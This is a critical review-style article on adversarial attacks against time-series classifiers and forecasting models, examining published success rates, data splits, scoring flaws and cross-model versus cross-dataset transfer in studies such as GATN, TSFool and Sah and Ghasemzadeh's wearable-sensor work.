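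Even in the datasets that contain new people, those people were not new to the generator. In GesturePebbleZ2, the victim had to classify gestures by two people who were not in its training data. But Karim and colleagues split the test file at random within each class, so the generator almost certainly trained on gestures by the same two people whose data it later altered.

Some of the 42 datasets would have allowed a stricter test without any resizing. FordA and FordB both contain engine noise, with 500 readings per series and the same two classes. NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax1 and NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax2 contain heart recordings from two positions on the chest, with 750 readings per series and 42 classes each. An attacker could have trained a generator on one dataset in a pair and used it against the classifier for the other.

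### How often the attacks succeeded

The table shows results for Wafer, which contains sensor readings from semiconductor manufacturing, and Trace, which contains simulated faults in a nuclear power plant. Wafer's UCR test file has 6,164 series and Trace's has 100, so the halves have 3,082 and 50. The table's counts are for the half on which Karim and colleagues trained the generator. They targeted class 1 in the main runs and then tried class 2 on Trace.

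| Attack | Trained against | Wafer, out of 3,082 | Trace, target class 1, out of 50 | Trace, target class 2, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, convolutional network | the victim | 2,805 | 1 | 37 |
| Black-box, convolutional network | a student | 543 | 0 | 1 |
| White-box, nearest neighbour | a student | 1,295 | 0 | 3 |
| Black-box, nearest neighbour | a student | 1,843 | 0 | 9 |

On Wafer, the white-box attack on the convolutional network succeeded on 91% of all the series in the training half, and the black-box attack succeeded on 18%. Much of the difference is probably because the student had to learn the victim's behaviour from its labels alone.

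The same attacks almost completely failed on Trace until Karim and colleagues changed the target class. The white-box attack on the network then went from 1 success to 37. The 200 series in Trace are divided equally among four classes, so about a quarter already belonged to the target class, and 37 out of 50 is close to the most a targeted attack could achieve. They explain that it is easier to turn a series into a class that resembles its own. A low count may therefore reflect a poor choice of target rather than a robust classifier.

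Although they trained the generator towards one target, their counts include series that ended up in some other wrong class.

Karim and colleagues concluded that all 42 datasets were susceptible, which is true in the sense that at least one attack succeeded on at least one series in each. But the black-box attack on the convolutional network had no more than five successes on 15 of the datasets. White-box access usually helped a lot against this network, but the black-box attack had more successes on five datasets, including FreezerSmallTrain, where it had 787 compared with 606 for the white-box attack.

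Karim and colleagues compared the attacks across all 42 datasets with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one set of paired numbers tends to be larger than another. The white-box attack on the network had the most successes, the two attacks on the nearest-neighbour classifier were about equal (p = 0.19), and the black-box attack on the network had the fewest. One sentence in the paper ranks the black-box attack on the network above both nearest-neighbour attacks, but in the tables it had fewer successes than the black-box attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier on about three-quarters of the datasets. The Wilcoxon test uses raw counts, so a dataset with a large test file can affect the result more than a small one.

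Many of the changes were fairly large. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 for FGSM, which limits the mean squared change to a series to 0.01. Only two of GATN's 42 white-box attacks on the network had an average change that small. For Wafer, the mean squared change was 0.42, equivalent to moving every reading by about 0.65 standard deviations if the data are z-normalised. The attack on StarLightCurves succeeded 899 times with a mean squared change of only 0.002.

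In the black-box attack on the network, the median mean squared change across the 42 datasets was 0.12, or about 0.35 standard deviations per reading. Karim and colleagues describe these perturbations as "indiscernible", but an engineer might well notice a change of that size in a smooth signal.

### What happened on the held-out half

The four attacks ranked in the same order on the held-out series. The white-box attack on the convolutional network produced the most successes, the two attacks on the nearest-neighbour classifier produced fewer, in similar numbers, and the black-box attack on the network produced the fewest. This supports the claim that GATN can generalise to new series from the same dataset, including when it trains against a student.

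It is hard to tell how well the generator generalises because the preprint shows the held-out counts only in a chart, while its detailed tables cover the main runs on the training half. If the generator fooled the classifier on close to 2,805 of the other 3,082 Wafer series, it would have learned a pattern that applies throughout the dataset. A much smaller number would suggest that it had partly memorised its training series.

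Karim and colleagues provide no results tables with their published code and refer readers to the paper instead. According to their guide, the code saves disk space by keeping only the generator for the last value of β. The code then evaluates that generator on the held-out half, even if another value worked better during training. If the paper's chart came from this code, its counts and those in the tables may come from different generators. Readers can't check this because the tables don't give the value of β for each count.

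Small datasets are a further problem because a single split can't distinguish good generalisation from poor when success rates are so low. If the black-box attack on the ECG200 network had the same 8% success rate on new heartbeats as in the training half, it could easily succeed on anywhere from one to eight of the 50 held-out beats by chance.

Karim and colleagues published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in October 2021. Its abstract describes the same method of attacking a classifier through a student model.

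### Was this kind of generalisation "uncommon"?

Karim and colleagues write that "such a generalization is uncommon to adversarial methodologies" and contrast GATN with FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which uses gradients to find the inputs that most affect the output. Neither of these two methods has a trained part, so the question of whether they generalise doesn't apply.

It is fairer to compare the network with other attacks that learn from a training set, which were already known to succeed on held-out data. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled image classifiers on new images from the same collection in 2016, and Baluja and Fischer tested their generators on held-out images in 2017. If a generator succeeded on one random half of the data but failed on the other, the likely explanation would be overfitting.

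The result was still useful for time series. Some UCR test files are so small that the generator had only a few dozen training examples, so it might have failed on new series. Karim and colleagues also believed they were the first to attack time-series classifiers in this way. Their evidence shows that a known property of trained attacks extends to a new kind of data, but it doesn't justify calling that property uncommon.

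The paper has no baseline that would show how much the generator contributes. An attacker with the same student could apply FGSM to it and send the result to the victim, and could do the same for held-out series without retraining. Karim and colleagues did not report how often this much simpler attack would succeed, so their results can't show whether GATN is better.

### Why the student stays with the attacker

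At one point, Karim and colleagues describe the attack as a single forward pass through GATN, but this omits the gradient that GATN needs for every new series. They acknowledge this need when they discuss portable devices and propose deploying GATN "with the paired student model".

The student is small, so the attack can still be quick, but GATN needs more computation per series than applying FGSM to the same student because it adds a generator pass. Baluja and Fischer's original network does not use the gradient.

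The student also ties the attack to one dataset. Its last layer has one output for each class, so a student trained on heartbeats can't usefully classify semiconductor faults. Its fully connected layers also fix the length of the input. If the convolutions cover five readings and each pooling step halves the length, a 96-reading heartbeat becomes 336 numbers at the first fully connected layer, while a 152-reading Wafer series would become 560.

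To attack a classifier for a new dataset, the attacker would therefore need suitable series, the victim's predictions for them and a newly trained student. Training that student is a form of retraining, even if the generator's weights stay the same. Karim and colleagues did not test whether an old generator could use gradients from a new student.

Their black-box attacker also needs more data than the term might suggest. The attacker needs series from the same source as the victim's training file, though not the file itself or any correct labels. Someone with no recordings from the target's setting could not carry out even this version of the attack.

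### The same claim for multivariate series

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020) extended the method to series with several channels. They again trained students to imitate the victims, and reported successful attacks on all 18 datasets. They repeated the claim that generalisation without retraining is uncommon, and again showed the held-out counts only in a chart.

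It is unclear which series the main counts cover. The paper's account of the data split is confused, and several counts are larger than half the test set:

| Dataset | Reported successes | Series in each half | Series in the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 223 | 150 | 300 |
| JapaneseVowels | 224 | 185 | 370 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 166 | 160 | 320 |
| AtrialFibrillation | 13 | 7 or 8 | 15 |

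The attack succeeded on 223 series from ArticularyWordRecognition, a dataset of tongue and lip movements during speech, but each half of the test set has only 150 series. If the count covers the whole test set, the success rate is 74%, but the count may mix series used to train the generator with held-out ones. At least 73 of the successes must then have been on held-out series, because the training half has only 150. That is a held-out success rate of at least 49%. For UWaveGestureLibrary, by the same reasoning, we can be sure of only 6 successes on the 160 held-out series, or about 4%.

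These lower limits depend on the assumption that the counts cover both halves and include each series once. If Harford and colleagues used a different split, the limits do not hold. Either way, the counts come from separate attacks on 18 datasets, so they do not measure how well a generator transfers between them.

*Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2021) presents a later version of the method. It replaces the generator with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few random variables and then reconstructs it. In tests on 30 datasets, a larger fraction of the attacks succeeded. One of the paper's highlights makes a broader claim, that the method works on "unseen data without requiring retraining". Readers who don't know how the data was split could easily take this to mean other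 datasets.

Later researchers changed the generator in different ways. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, used a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell altered series from real ones. Baronov and colleagues name the 2019 and 2020 studies as predecessors of GENADA, which has no gradient input. They write that designing "temporally consistent and transferable perturbations" remains an active area of research.

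The multivariate attack did worse in an outside comparison. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) tested it on three datasets of human movement, in which each series records the positions of a person's joints. Against three neural networks, the attack reached its target label in 0% to 12.9% of cases, while the paper's own method, BASAR, succeeded every time.

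The comparison is not entirely neutral, since its purpose was to demonstrate a competing attack. It also required the method to make the victim predict a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. But it shows that the method can perform poorly on data and classifiers its developers did not choose, even when no trained generator is moved from one dataset to another.

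## Does success against a new model imply success on a new dataset?

The black-box attacks of Karim and colleagues worked only when a perturbation that fooled the student also fooled the victim. Researchers call this "transfer", but the word does not imply that an attack carries over to new data. In three studies from 2022 to 2026 that report transfer between time-series models, the model used to make the perturbation and the victim share a dataset. The same is true of GENADA's results across architectures and of some experiments on wearable sensors. This is cross-model transfer, and there is a simple reason to expect it to be easier than cross-dataset transfer.

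### Why models of the same data share weaknesses

Suppose that two linear classifiers learn to recognise infarctions from the heartbeats in ECG200, and that an attacker who knows only the first runs FGSM against it. If every weight in the second model has size m, and the two models' weights have the same sign at a share q of the n readings, the second model's score moves by

ε · m · n · (2q − 1)

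With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the full shift for a heartbeat is 4.8. It falls to 2.9 if the signs agree at 80% of readings (q = 0.8), and to zero if they agree at half. Both models learned from the same heartbeats and labels. If infarctions lower one part of the trace, both models need weights there that respond to the drop, so q should be well above a half.

Now suppose the second model classifies homes by their electricity use, with one reading every 15 minutes. A day also has 96 readings, so the heartbeat perturbation fits. But the 50th reading is now power use around midday, and neither model's training would make their weights agree there. The shifts should mostly cancel out. Some chance agreement is still likely, especially if neighbouring readings tend to have weights of the same sign, so an occasional success between unrelated datasets wouldn't be surprising.

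Deep networks are nonlinear, and two of them can learn the same task in quite different ways. Training both on the same dataset makes transfer between them more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### One change per reading in a forecast

A forecaster usually reads a sliding window of recent values. If the window holds 96 readings and moves forward one reading at a time, each reading appears in up to 96 windows. Most attacks perturb each window separately, so they may raise the 3 p.m. reading in one window and lower it in the next. Someone who tampers with a meter can't do this, because the meter records only one value for 3 p.m.

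*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, from February 2026, therefore requires a single change pₜ for each time step t, which applies in every window that contains it:

|pₜ| ≤ ε · |vₜ|

Here vₜ is the original reading and ε is 0.1. A reading of 200 can become anything from 180 to 220, but its new value must be the same in all 96 windows.

To choose pₜ, the attack computes the gradient of the forecast error for every window and adds up the gradients that belong to the same time step:

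gₜ = Σ ∂L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)/∂vₜ, over all windows i that contain t

The attack keeps a running total of these sums, scaled to a common size, and changes each reading by 1% of its value according to the sign of the total. It repeats this ten times. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary iterated attack, since both need one gradient per window at each step.

The sum includes windows that begin at t and run into the future. With 96 readings of input and 96 of forecast, the attacker needs values up to 191 steps after the reading being changed, which is almost eight days for hourly data. The method is therefore a test of worst-case damage rather than an attack on a live system. Needing future values also means that the attacker fits the perturbation to the same series on which the study measures the damage, so the test doesn't even involve held-out series.

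The study trained four forecasters on each of three datasets: ETTh1 (readings from an electricity transformer), Electricity (power consumption) and Traffic (road occupancy). FreTS is built from simple fully connected layers, SegRNN is recurrent, TimesNet is convolutional and iTransformer is a transformer. Each served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other three. The table shows the percentage rise in the average squared error of those three victims.

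| Surrogate | ETTh1 | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 8.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| SegRNN | 9.0 | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| TimesNet | 4.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| iTransformer | 4.7 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| White-box attack, average of the four models | 10.9 | 25.7 | 9.5 |

Transfer was modest and depended on the pair of models. On Electricity, perturbations made on FreTS raised iTransformer's error by 17.5%, while those made on iTransformer raised FreTS's error by 7.8%. On Traffic, SegRNN's forecasts became slightly more accurate under perturbations from each of the other three models.

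The new method raised the error by an average of 6.5% on ETTh1, 8.0% on Electricity and 2.1% on Traffic, compared with 4.3%, 4.4% and 0.6% for the best of the eight rival attacks. But the rivals were at a disadvantage because they produce a different perturbation for each window, and the study made them consistent by picking one of these at random for each time step.

A further test on Traffic used TimesNet as the surrogate and let the competing attacks change each window freely. FGSM raised TimesNet's own error by 86%. The same perturbations raised the error of FreTS by 1.5% and iTransformer by 2.0%, and lowered that of SegRNN by 3.0%. So an attack can nearly double one model's error and have almost no effect on other models of the same traffic data. The new method raised TimesNet's error by only 15%, but it transferred slightly better to all three other models.

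The new method's perturbations look similar across models, while those from an ordinary attack with momentum differ considerably from model to model. Adding up gradients over many windows may average out the quirks of a single model and leave the weaknesses that all four models share. Those shared weaknesses could still come from the dataset, for example from the times when particular roads fill up. The study did not apply perturbations from one dataset to another.

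### From a residual network to a recurrent one

*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on recurrent classifiers and compares it with nine others on ten UCR datasets. The "Transfer Attack" baseline had an average success rate of 19.54%, while the other methods reached 70% to 88%.

For this baseline, Wang and colleagues used perturbed series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had already published, made with an iterated gradient attack on residual networks. Wang and colleagues gave these series to LSTMs trained for the same datasets, changing the architecture but not the dataset. For example, a perturbation made on a ResNet for ECG200 went to an LSTM for ECG200.

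The true rate of transfer may be much lower than 19.54%, because the success rate seems to include series that the LSTM gets wrong without any attack. On CBF, a three-class dataset, one of the other attacks scored 87.1%, although the classifier was right on only 75.1% of the original series. The score could not exceed 75.1% if it measured the share of all series that went from right to wrong. On ECG200, which has two classes, three attacks scored exactly 74%, the same as the classifier's original accuracy. An attack that reversed every prediction would produce this score, because the 74 right predictions would become wrong and the 26 wrong ones would become right.

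If this reading is correct, the fair comparison is with the LSTM's ordinary error rate. This comparison is possible for the six datasets where the published set of perturbed series is the same size as the set Wang and colleagues used for the other baselines.

| Dataset | Error without an attack (%) | "Success" of the transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CBF | 24.9 | 25.8 |
| ECG200 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
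| GunPoint | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| ProximalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect | 21.3 | 15.8 |

The averages are 15.4% and 16.0%, so the perturbations hardly affected the LSTMs. However, the gap between this baseline and the direct attacks does not cleanly measure how much is lost in transfer, because the direct version of the iterated attack made changes about three times as large relative to the range of the data (22.7% versus 7.7%).

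### Transfer between self-supervised models

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, found stronger transfer. Kroll attacked three self-supervised models on all 128 UCR datasets. Each model learns a compact representation of a series without labels, and a support vector classifier then learns to assign labels from that representation.

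For each dataset, Kroll trained a surrogate on 15% of the training file, which was withheld from the victim. Kroll then attacked the surrogate using projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated gradient attack with a random starting point, with a budget of 0.1 on normalised data. The perturbed test series were then given to the victim. The table shows how much accuracy the victim lost, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

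| Victim | White-box PGD | Surrogate: TS2Vec | Surrogate: TS-TCC | Surrogate: Series2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 27.7 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| TS-TCC | 20.1 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| TS2Vec | 7.3 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 6.6 |

The transferred attacks did about half as much damage as the white-box attack against Series2Vec, but roughly matched it against the other two models. That match is surprising because the surrogate for ECG200 learned from only 15 heartbeats, so its gradients should be a poor substitute for the victim's.

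Kroll suggests that TS-TCC has misleading gradients, which would weaken the white-box attack. This is supported by another result, in which TS-TCC lost 8.6% of its accuracy to an attack with many small steps but 12.0% to the single step of FGSM. For TS2Vec, a simpler explanation is that any perturbation of this size would cause part of the drop in accuracy, since the model lost between 6.6% and 8.0% under all seven attacks. A comparison with random noise would help to settle this, but the thesis doesn't include one. Kroll also ran each combination only once.

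The thesis includes a universal perturbation that needs no gradients. Kroll's algorithm starts with random perturbations, queries the victim to see which ones change the most labels on the 15% slice, and combines and mutates the best. When the final perturbation was added to every test series, Series2Vec lost 29% of its accuracy, slightly more than it lost under white-box PGD. TS-TCC lost 11% and TS2Vec 7%. One fixed perturbation can therefore carry over from a small slice to the test file, but Kroll evolved a new one for each dataset and victim.

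Training a surrogate on separate series is a more realistic test than training it on the victim's own data, but those series still come from the same archive file and have the same classes, length and scaling. An attacker who moves to a new dataset normally faces a new model and also loses these similarities. Cross-model results are therefore better treated as a rough upper bound on cross-dataset transfer than as evidence for it. Transfer could still exceed that bound if the new victim is unusually fragile.

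### When many datasets share one victim

Some recent forecasting models, called time-series foundation models, learn from a large collection of series from many fields, and users then apply them to their own data without further training. The same weights might forecast electricity demand for one company and sales for another. Moving an attack between these companies involves new data but the same victim model, so it would not be cross-dataset transfer in the strict sense, although it would still save the attacker from retraining.

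Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including solar power, road traffic, weather, births and retail sales. They used the released weights unchanged and, in the main tests, gave the models 128 readings as input.

Their attacks are either untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack pushes the forecast as far as possible from the model's original forecast, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true future. A targeted attack pulls the forecast towards a chosen shape, such as the original forecast flipped upside down or with a steady drift added.

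Two numbers set the perturbation budget. The attacker may change a share r of the readings, by default the most recent ones, and each by at most

ε · Var(x)

where Var(x) is the variance of the input. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 1 for both r and ε. On a series with a variance of 1, the largest budget lets every reading move by a full standard deviation, ten times the 0.1 that Kroll allowed.

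Scaling by the variance is an odd choice because variance is in squared units. For a series with a standard deviation of 10, the variance is 100, so ε = 0.25 allows changes of 25, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same ε allows changes of only 0.025 standard deviations. Unless the series were standardised first, the attacks were allowed much larger changes, relative to the standard deviation, on some datasets than on others.

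Zhang and colleagues used PGD with 300 steps on the four models that provide usable gradients. The other two, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, do not because they convert readings into discrete bins. SimBA, a black-box attack, works on all six. It tries adding a pattern to the input and then subtracting it, and keeps the change if the forecast moves further in the desired direction. The table shows the rise in forecast error under untargeted attacks, averaged over the eight datasets and all budgets.

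| Forecaster | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 3,305% | 224% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 135% |
| TimeMoE | 31% | 77% |
| Chronos | – | 43% |
| Moirai | 92% | 40% |
| UniTS | 47% | 7% |

TimesFM was by far the most fragile model, and its error on solar power rose to about 50 times the original. It was also one of the most accurate models without an attack. Targeted PGD attacks meant to rescale, flip or tilt its whole forecast moved the forecast 58% to 80% of the way to the attacker's target. Changing only part of a forecast was harder, and against most of the other models, attempts to do so often left the forecast further from the target than before.

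UniTS held up best overall, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on several tasks at once. TimeMoE, which sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks, resisted PGD but not SimBA. PGD has full access to the model, while SimBA can only send queries, so PGD should do at least as well. TimeMoE's low PGD figure therefore probably means that its structure disrupts the gradients, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and not that the model is robust. The six models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which design feature protects them.

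In principle, an attack is easier to reuse on a new dataset if the victim model stays the same. Suppose an attacker downloads a public forecaster, trains a generator on electricity data to push its forecasts upwards, and then attacks a retailer that uses the same weights to forecast sales. If the model receives 128 readings at a time from both datasets, the perturbation fits without cropping. There are no class labels to match, and "upwards" means the same for sales as for electricity. Most of these public models also rescale each input, so the attacker could express the perturbation in standard deviations of the input. In terms of the theory behind GENADA, only the data distribution D changes, while the model f stays the same.

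One finding suggests that some weaknesses belong to the model rather than the data. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be most sensitive to the latest readings. Moirai was also sensitive at particular positions that recurred across datasets, perhaps because it processes readings in blocks. An attacker could use these patterns to decide where to alter a new series, but would still need to know whether to raise or lower each reading, which may depend on the series itself.

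Zhang and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for every input, so their results measure how vulnerable the models are to tailored attacks. They don't show whether a universal perturbation or a trained generator would transfer from electricity data to sales data. The damage also varied widely between datasets, even with the same weights. PGD raised UniTS's error by 146% on retail sales but only 6% on births.

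## Do adversarial examples made on one sensor dataset fool models trained on another?

Unlike the experiments in the previous section, which changed only the model, Sah and Ghasemzadeh's study of wearable motion sensors changed both the model and the dataset. It is probably the most direct test of cross-dataset transfer for time series. Small perturbations had little effect on two of the three target models. Large ones had success rates of up to 82.5%, but that figure probably includes predictions that were wrong before the attack, and the study didn't test random noise for comparison.

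Sah and Ghasemzadeh reversed their conclusion between versions of their study. The first version, from March 2020, used two datasets and reported "strong untargeted transferability in all cases". The 2021 revision added a third dataset and a new measure of success, and found "very low" transfer between datasets. The journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024), reached the same conclusion as the 2021 revision and explained the scoring in more detail.

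### Three datasets and five attacks

All three datasets contain readings from accelerometers, which measure acceleration along three axes. The one called UCI is not part of the UCR archive.

| Dataset | People | Activities | Position of the sensor | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 30 | 6, in a lab | waist | 10,299 |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 12, outside a lab | chest, right wrist and left ankle | 5,133 |
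| Daily Log | 7 | 6, in daily life | wherever the wearer chose | 16,434 |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh gave the datasets the same sampling rate, window length and range, but they still weren't equivalent. The scaling maps each dataset's lowest reading to −1 and its highest to 1. The raw readings run from −1.36 to 5.0 in UCI and from −22.43 to 26.19 in MHEALTH. If the scaling used these overall ranges, a raw reading of zero became about −0.57 in UCI and −0.08 in MHEALTH, so the two models learned different values for the same physical state.

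The five attacks included FGSM and its iterated version. The momentum attack is also iterated, but it adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones, so a single odd gradient doesn't reverse its direction. The saliency map attack alters only the readings that affect the output most. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The perturbation budgets were 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, though the Carlini-Wagner results hardly varied with the budget. The iterated attacks took 50 steps.

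All five attacks use the source model, to which the attacker has white-box access, to compute a separate perturbation for each window. The study therefore tests whether finished adversarial examples transfer, not whether a trained generator does. The altered windows also came from the source dataset. To attack the MHEALTH model, for example, Sah and Ghasemzadeh gave it altered UCI windows. An attacker with a reusable generator would normally want to alter MHEALTH windows, because those are the model's input in normal use.

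### A new model, a new wearer and a new position

Before changing the dataset, Sah and Ghasemzadeh tried three smaller steps.

In the first, they changed only the type of model. They summarised each window with 45 statistics, attacked a neural network that used these statistics, and tested the altered statistics on five other kinds of classifier trained on the same dataset. With ε = 0.5, the iterated attack on UCI scored 84.8% against a support vector classifier, or 35% when it had to produce the label "sitting". Targeted scores reached 77% on MHEALTH but were often zero on Daily Log. These attacks altered the statistics directly, and no real signal may have the resulting combination of, say, mean and maximum, so an attacker who can alter only the sensor readings might do worse.

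Sah and Ghasemzadeh next tested transfer between different people in the same dataset. For this and the later steps, they used raw windows and two convolutional networks with the same architecture. Here, they trained one network on about half the people and the other on the rest. The target model classified the other group's clean data with 62% accuracy on UCI and 81% on MHEALTH, and untargeted attacks transferred well. On Daily Log, its accuracy was only 34%, and the attacks transferred less well. Targeted attacks mostly failed on all three datasets.

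They then varied the sensor's position, using the three in MHEALTH. The table compares the target model's accuracy on clean windows from the source position with the attacks' scores.

| Source → target | Accuracy on clean source windows | Untargeted score | Targeted score ("sitting") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest → left ankle | 18.8% | 0% to 40% | almost 0% |
| Right wrist → chest | 23.6% | above 90% at best | up to 80% |
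| Left ankle → right wrist | 19.9% | up to 98% | 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that attacks transfer between nearby sensors, such as those on the wrist and chest, and poorly between distant ones. Two results count against this. The untargeted attack from the ankle did very well on the wrist, although these sensors are far apart. In the first version of the study, targeted attacks from the chest to the wrist succeeded on at most 0.35% of windows. These attacks used "walking" as the target label, whereas those from the wrist to the chest used "sitting".

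The target label may matter more than the distance. Suppose the chest model tends to label windows "sitting" when they are unlike its training data. It would then give many distorted wrist windows that label, and a targeted attack aiming for "sitting" would appear to succeed. The same distortion would fail if the attacker had chosen "walking". Similarly, the universal perturbations described earlier pushed images towards a few dominant labels.

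### From one dataset to another

In the last step, the two networks again had the same architecture but were trained on different datasets. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested transfer in one direction for each pair of datasets. The table gives untargeted scores, in per cent, for the smallest and largest budgets.

| Source → target | Attack | Source, ε = 0.1 | Target, ε = 0.1 | Source, ε = 0.9 | Target, ε = 0.9 |
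|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI → MHEALTH | FGSM | 74.09 | 0.11 | 89.74 | 36.15 |
| UCI → MHEALTH | Momentum | 86.79 | 0.19 | 96.07 | 40.23 |
| Daily Log → UCI | FGSM | 69.53 | 11.80 | 90.84 | 82.52 |
| Daily Log → UCI | Momentum | 93.01 | 8.51 | 99.48 | 74.73 |
| MHEALTH → Daily Log | FGSM | 64.58 | 24.35 | 92.54 | 31.25 |
| MHEALTH → Daily Log | Momentum | 82.69 | 25.56 | 100.00 | 39.98 |

The attack success rate drops most from source to target between UCI and MHEALTH. At ε = 0.1, the momentum attack succeeded 87% of the time on the model used to make the adversarial examples and 0.19% of the time on the model trained on the other dataset. Raising ε to 0.25 increased the success rate on the second model to only 0.97%. Most of the increase came at ε = 0.5 and 0.9.

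The saliency map attack scored 0.11% on the MHEALTH model at every budget, while its score on the UCI model rose from 52% to 96%. The Carlini-Wagner attack scored 100% on every source model but 0.03% on the MHEALTH model, about 6% on the UCI model and 13% on the Daily Log model.

The journal article's main text describes the scores for the third pair, which appear only in an appendix, as very similar to those for the first. This is true at ε = 0.9, where the momentum attack scored about 40% on both targets, but at ε = 0.1 it scored 25.56% on the Daily Log model and 0.19% on the other. The Daily Log model was therefore the easiest of the three targets to disturb with a small perturbation. This fits poorly with the article's advice to train on large datasets from daily life because such models resist transferred attacks better.

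Targeted attacks from UCI to MHEALTH and from MHEALTH to Daily Log scored 0% for every attack and budget. From Daily Log to UCI, the best targeted score was 11.70%, from the iterated attack at ε = 0.1. With a larger budget of ε = 0.9, the same attack scored only 4.17% on the UCI model, compared with 97% on the model it was made on.

### Which predictions does the score count?

The first version of the study reported the raw share of windows that the target model misclassified. Without any attack, the MHEALTH model already misclassified 80.99% of UCI windows. Some of these errors were inevitable because UCI has a label for walking downstairs and MHEALTH does not. Under four of the five attacks, the share stayed below 90% at every budget, so those attacks reduced the model's accuracy by less than about nine percentage points. Sah and Ghasemzadeh acknowledged in the text that the share did not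 measure transfer between these datasets, but they still claimed strong transfer in the abstract.

The later versions use the success score. The journal version adds that the score covers only windows that did not fool the target model before the attack, a rule the formula leaves out.

However, the published scores are hard to reconcile with the rule. The chest model labelled only 23.6% of clean wrist windows correctly, so at most 23.6% of all windows could go from right to wrong, yet the best untargeted score was above 90%. The score could still be a share of the windows that the model first labelled correctly.

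The untargeted cross-dataset scores probably include windows that the target model already misclassified before the attack. All the untargeted scores for Daily Log and UCI correspond to whole numbers of windows out of 4,109, which is a quarter of the Daily Log dataset and presumably its entire test set. The score of 82.52% would then be 3,391 windows. If the UCI model had classified all of these correctly before the attack, its accuracy on clean Daily Log windows would have been at least 82.5%. That is unlikely, because even a model trained on three people from Daily Log correctly classified only 25% of the windows from the other four.

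More likely, the score counts every window whose predicted label changed, like the fooling rate that Baronov and colleagues use. One sentence in the journal version supports this reading by defining misclassification as the altered window getting a different label from the clean one. If someone is sitting and the model's prediction changes from "standing" to "walking", the attack would count as a success even though the model was wrong both times.

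On this reading, the 0.19% for the momentum attack on the MHEALTH model is 5 windows out of 2,575, and the 40.23% is 1,036 windows. The MHEALTH model may have misclassified most of those before the attack. The low scores are still good evidence that small perturbations don't transfer from UCI to MHEALTH, because almost no predictions changed, but the high scores are much weaker evidence of damage.

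### Would random noise do the same?

A budget of 0.9 is very large for data scaled to between −1 and 1. FGSM could move a reading by 45% of the full range, with the only other limit being that the result stay between −1 and 1. In raw units, this is about 2.9 for UCI and 21.9 for MHEALTH. Even ε = 0.1 is 5% of the range, and because the dataset's most extreme readings set that range, the change could be large compared with the variation in a quiet window.

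At ε = 0.9, the iterated attacks can move a reading by the full 0.9, because they take 50 steps of up to 0.018 each. Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that these attacks still stay close to the original window because each step is so small, and their example plots do show much smaller changes than for FGSM. They also point out that people can't easily judge by eye whether a motion signal is genuine, and that an attacker could send any signal typical of the desired activity. This makes results at the largest budgets even less informative, since an attacker with that much freedom might do better to replay a recording of someone sitting.

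Researchers can separate transfer from general disruption by adding random noise of the same size and counting how many predictions change. If noise at ε = 0.9 also changed the UCI model's label for about 80% of Daily Log windows, FGSM's score of 82.52% would not be evidence of transfer. Sah and Ghasemzadeh report no such comparison for their own models.

Some of their results suggest that disruption plays a part. FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.1, designed to make Daily Log windows look like sitting, succeeded on only 0.43% of windows against their own source model but on 11.51% against the UCI model. Most of the successes on the UCI model therefore can't have transferred from the source model, and the UCI model probably tends to label distorted windows as sitting.

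The untargeted scores for the same pair are harder to interpret. At ε = 0.9, the iterated attack scored higher than FGSM on the source model (99.5% vs. 90.8%) but lower on the target (55.1% vs. 82.5%). FGSM's advantage on the target could come from greater distortion, since it changes every reading by the full budget, but a one-step attack can also transfer better because it fits the source model less closely. A noise test would help distinguish the two explanations.

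In an experiment within UCI, Sah and Ghasemzadeh made adversarial examples for a nearest-neighbour classifier with ε = 0.5. The examples had success rates of 86.0% against that classifier and 89.8% against a random forest, which combines many decision trees. This also suggests that the attack did not depend on the particular weaknesses of one model, since such an attack would be unlikely to work better on another.

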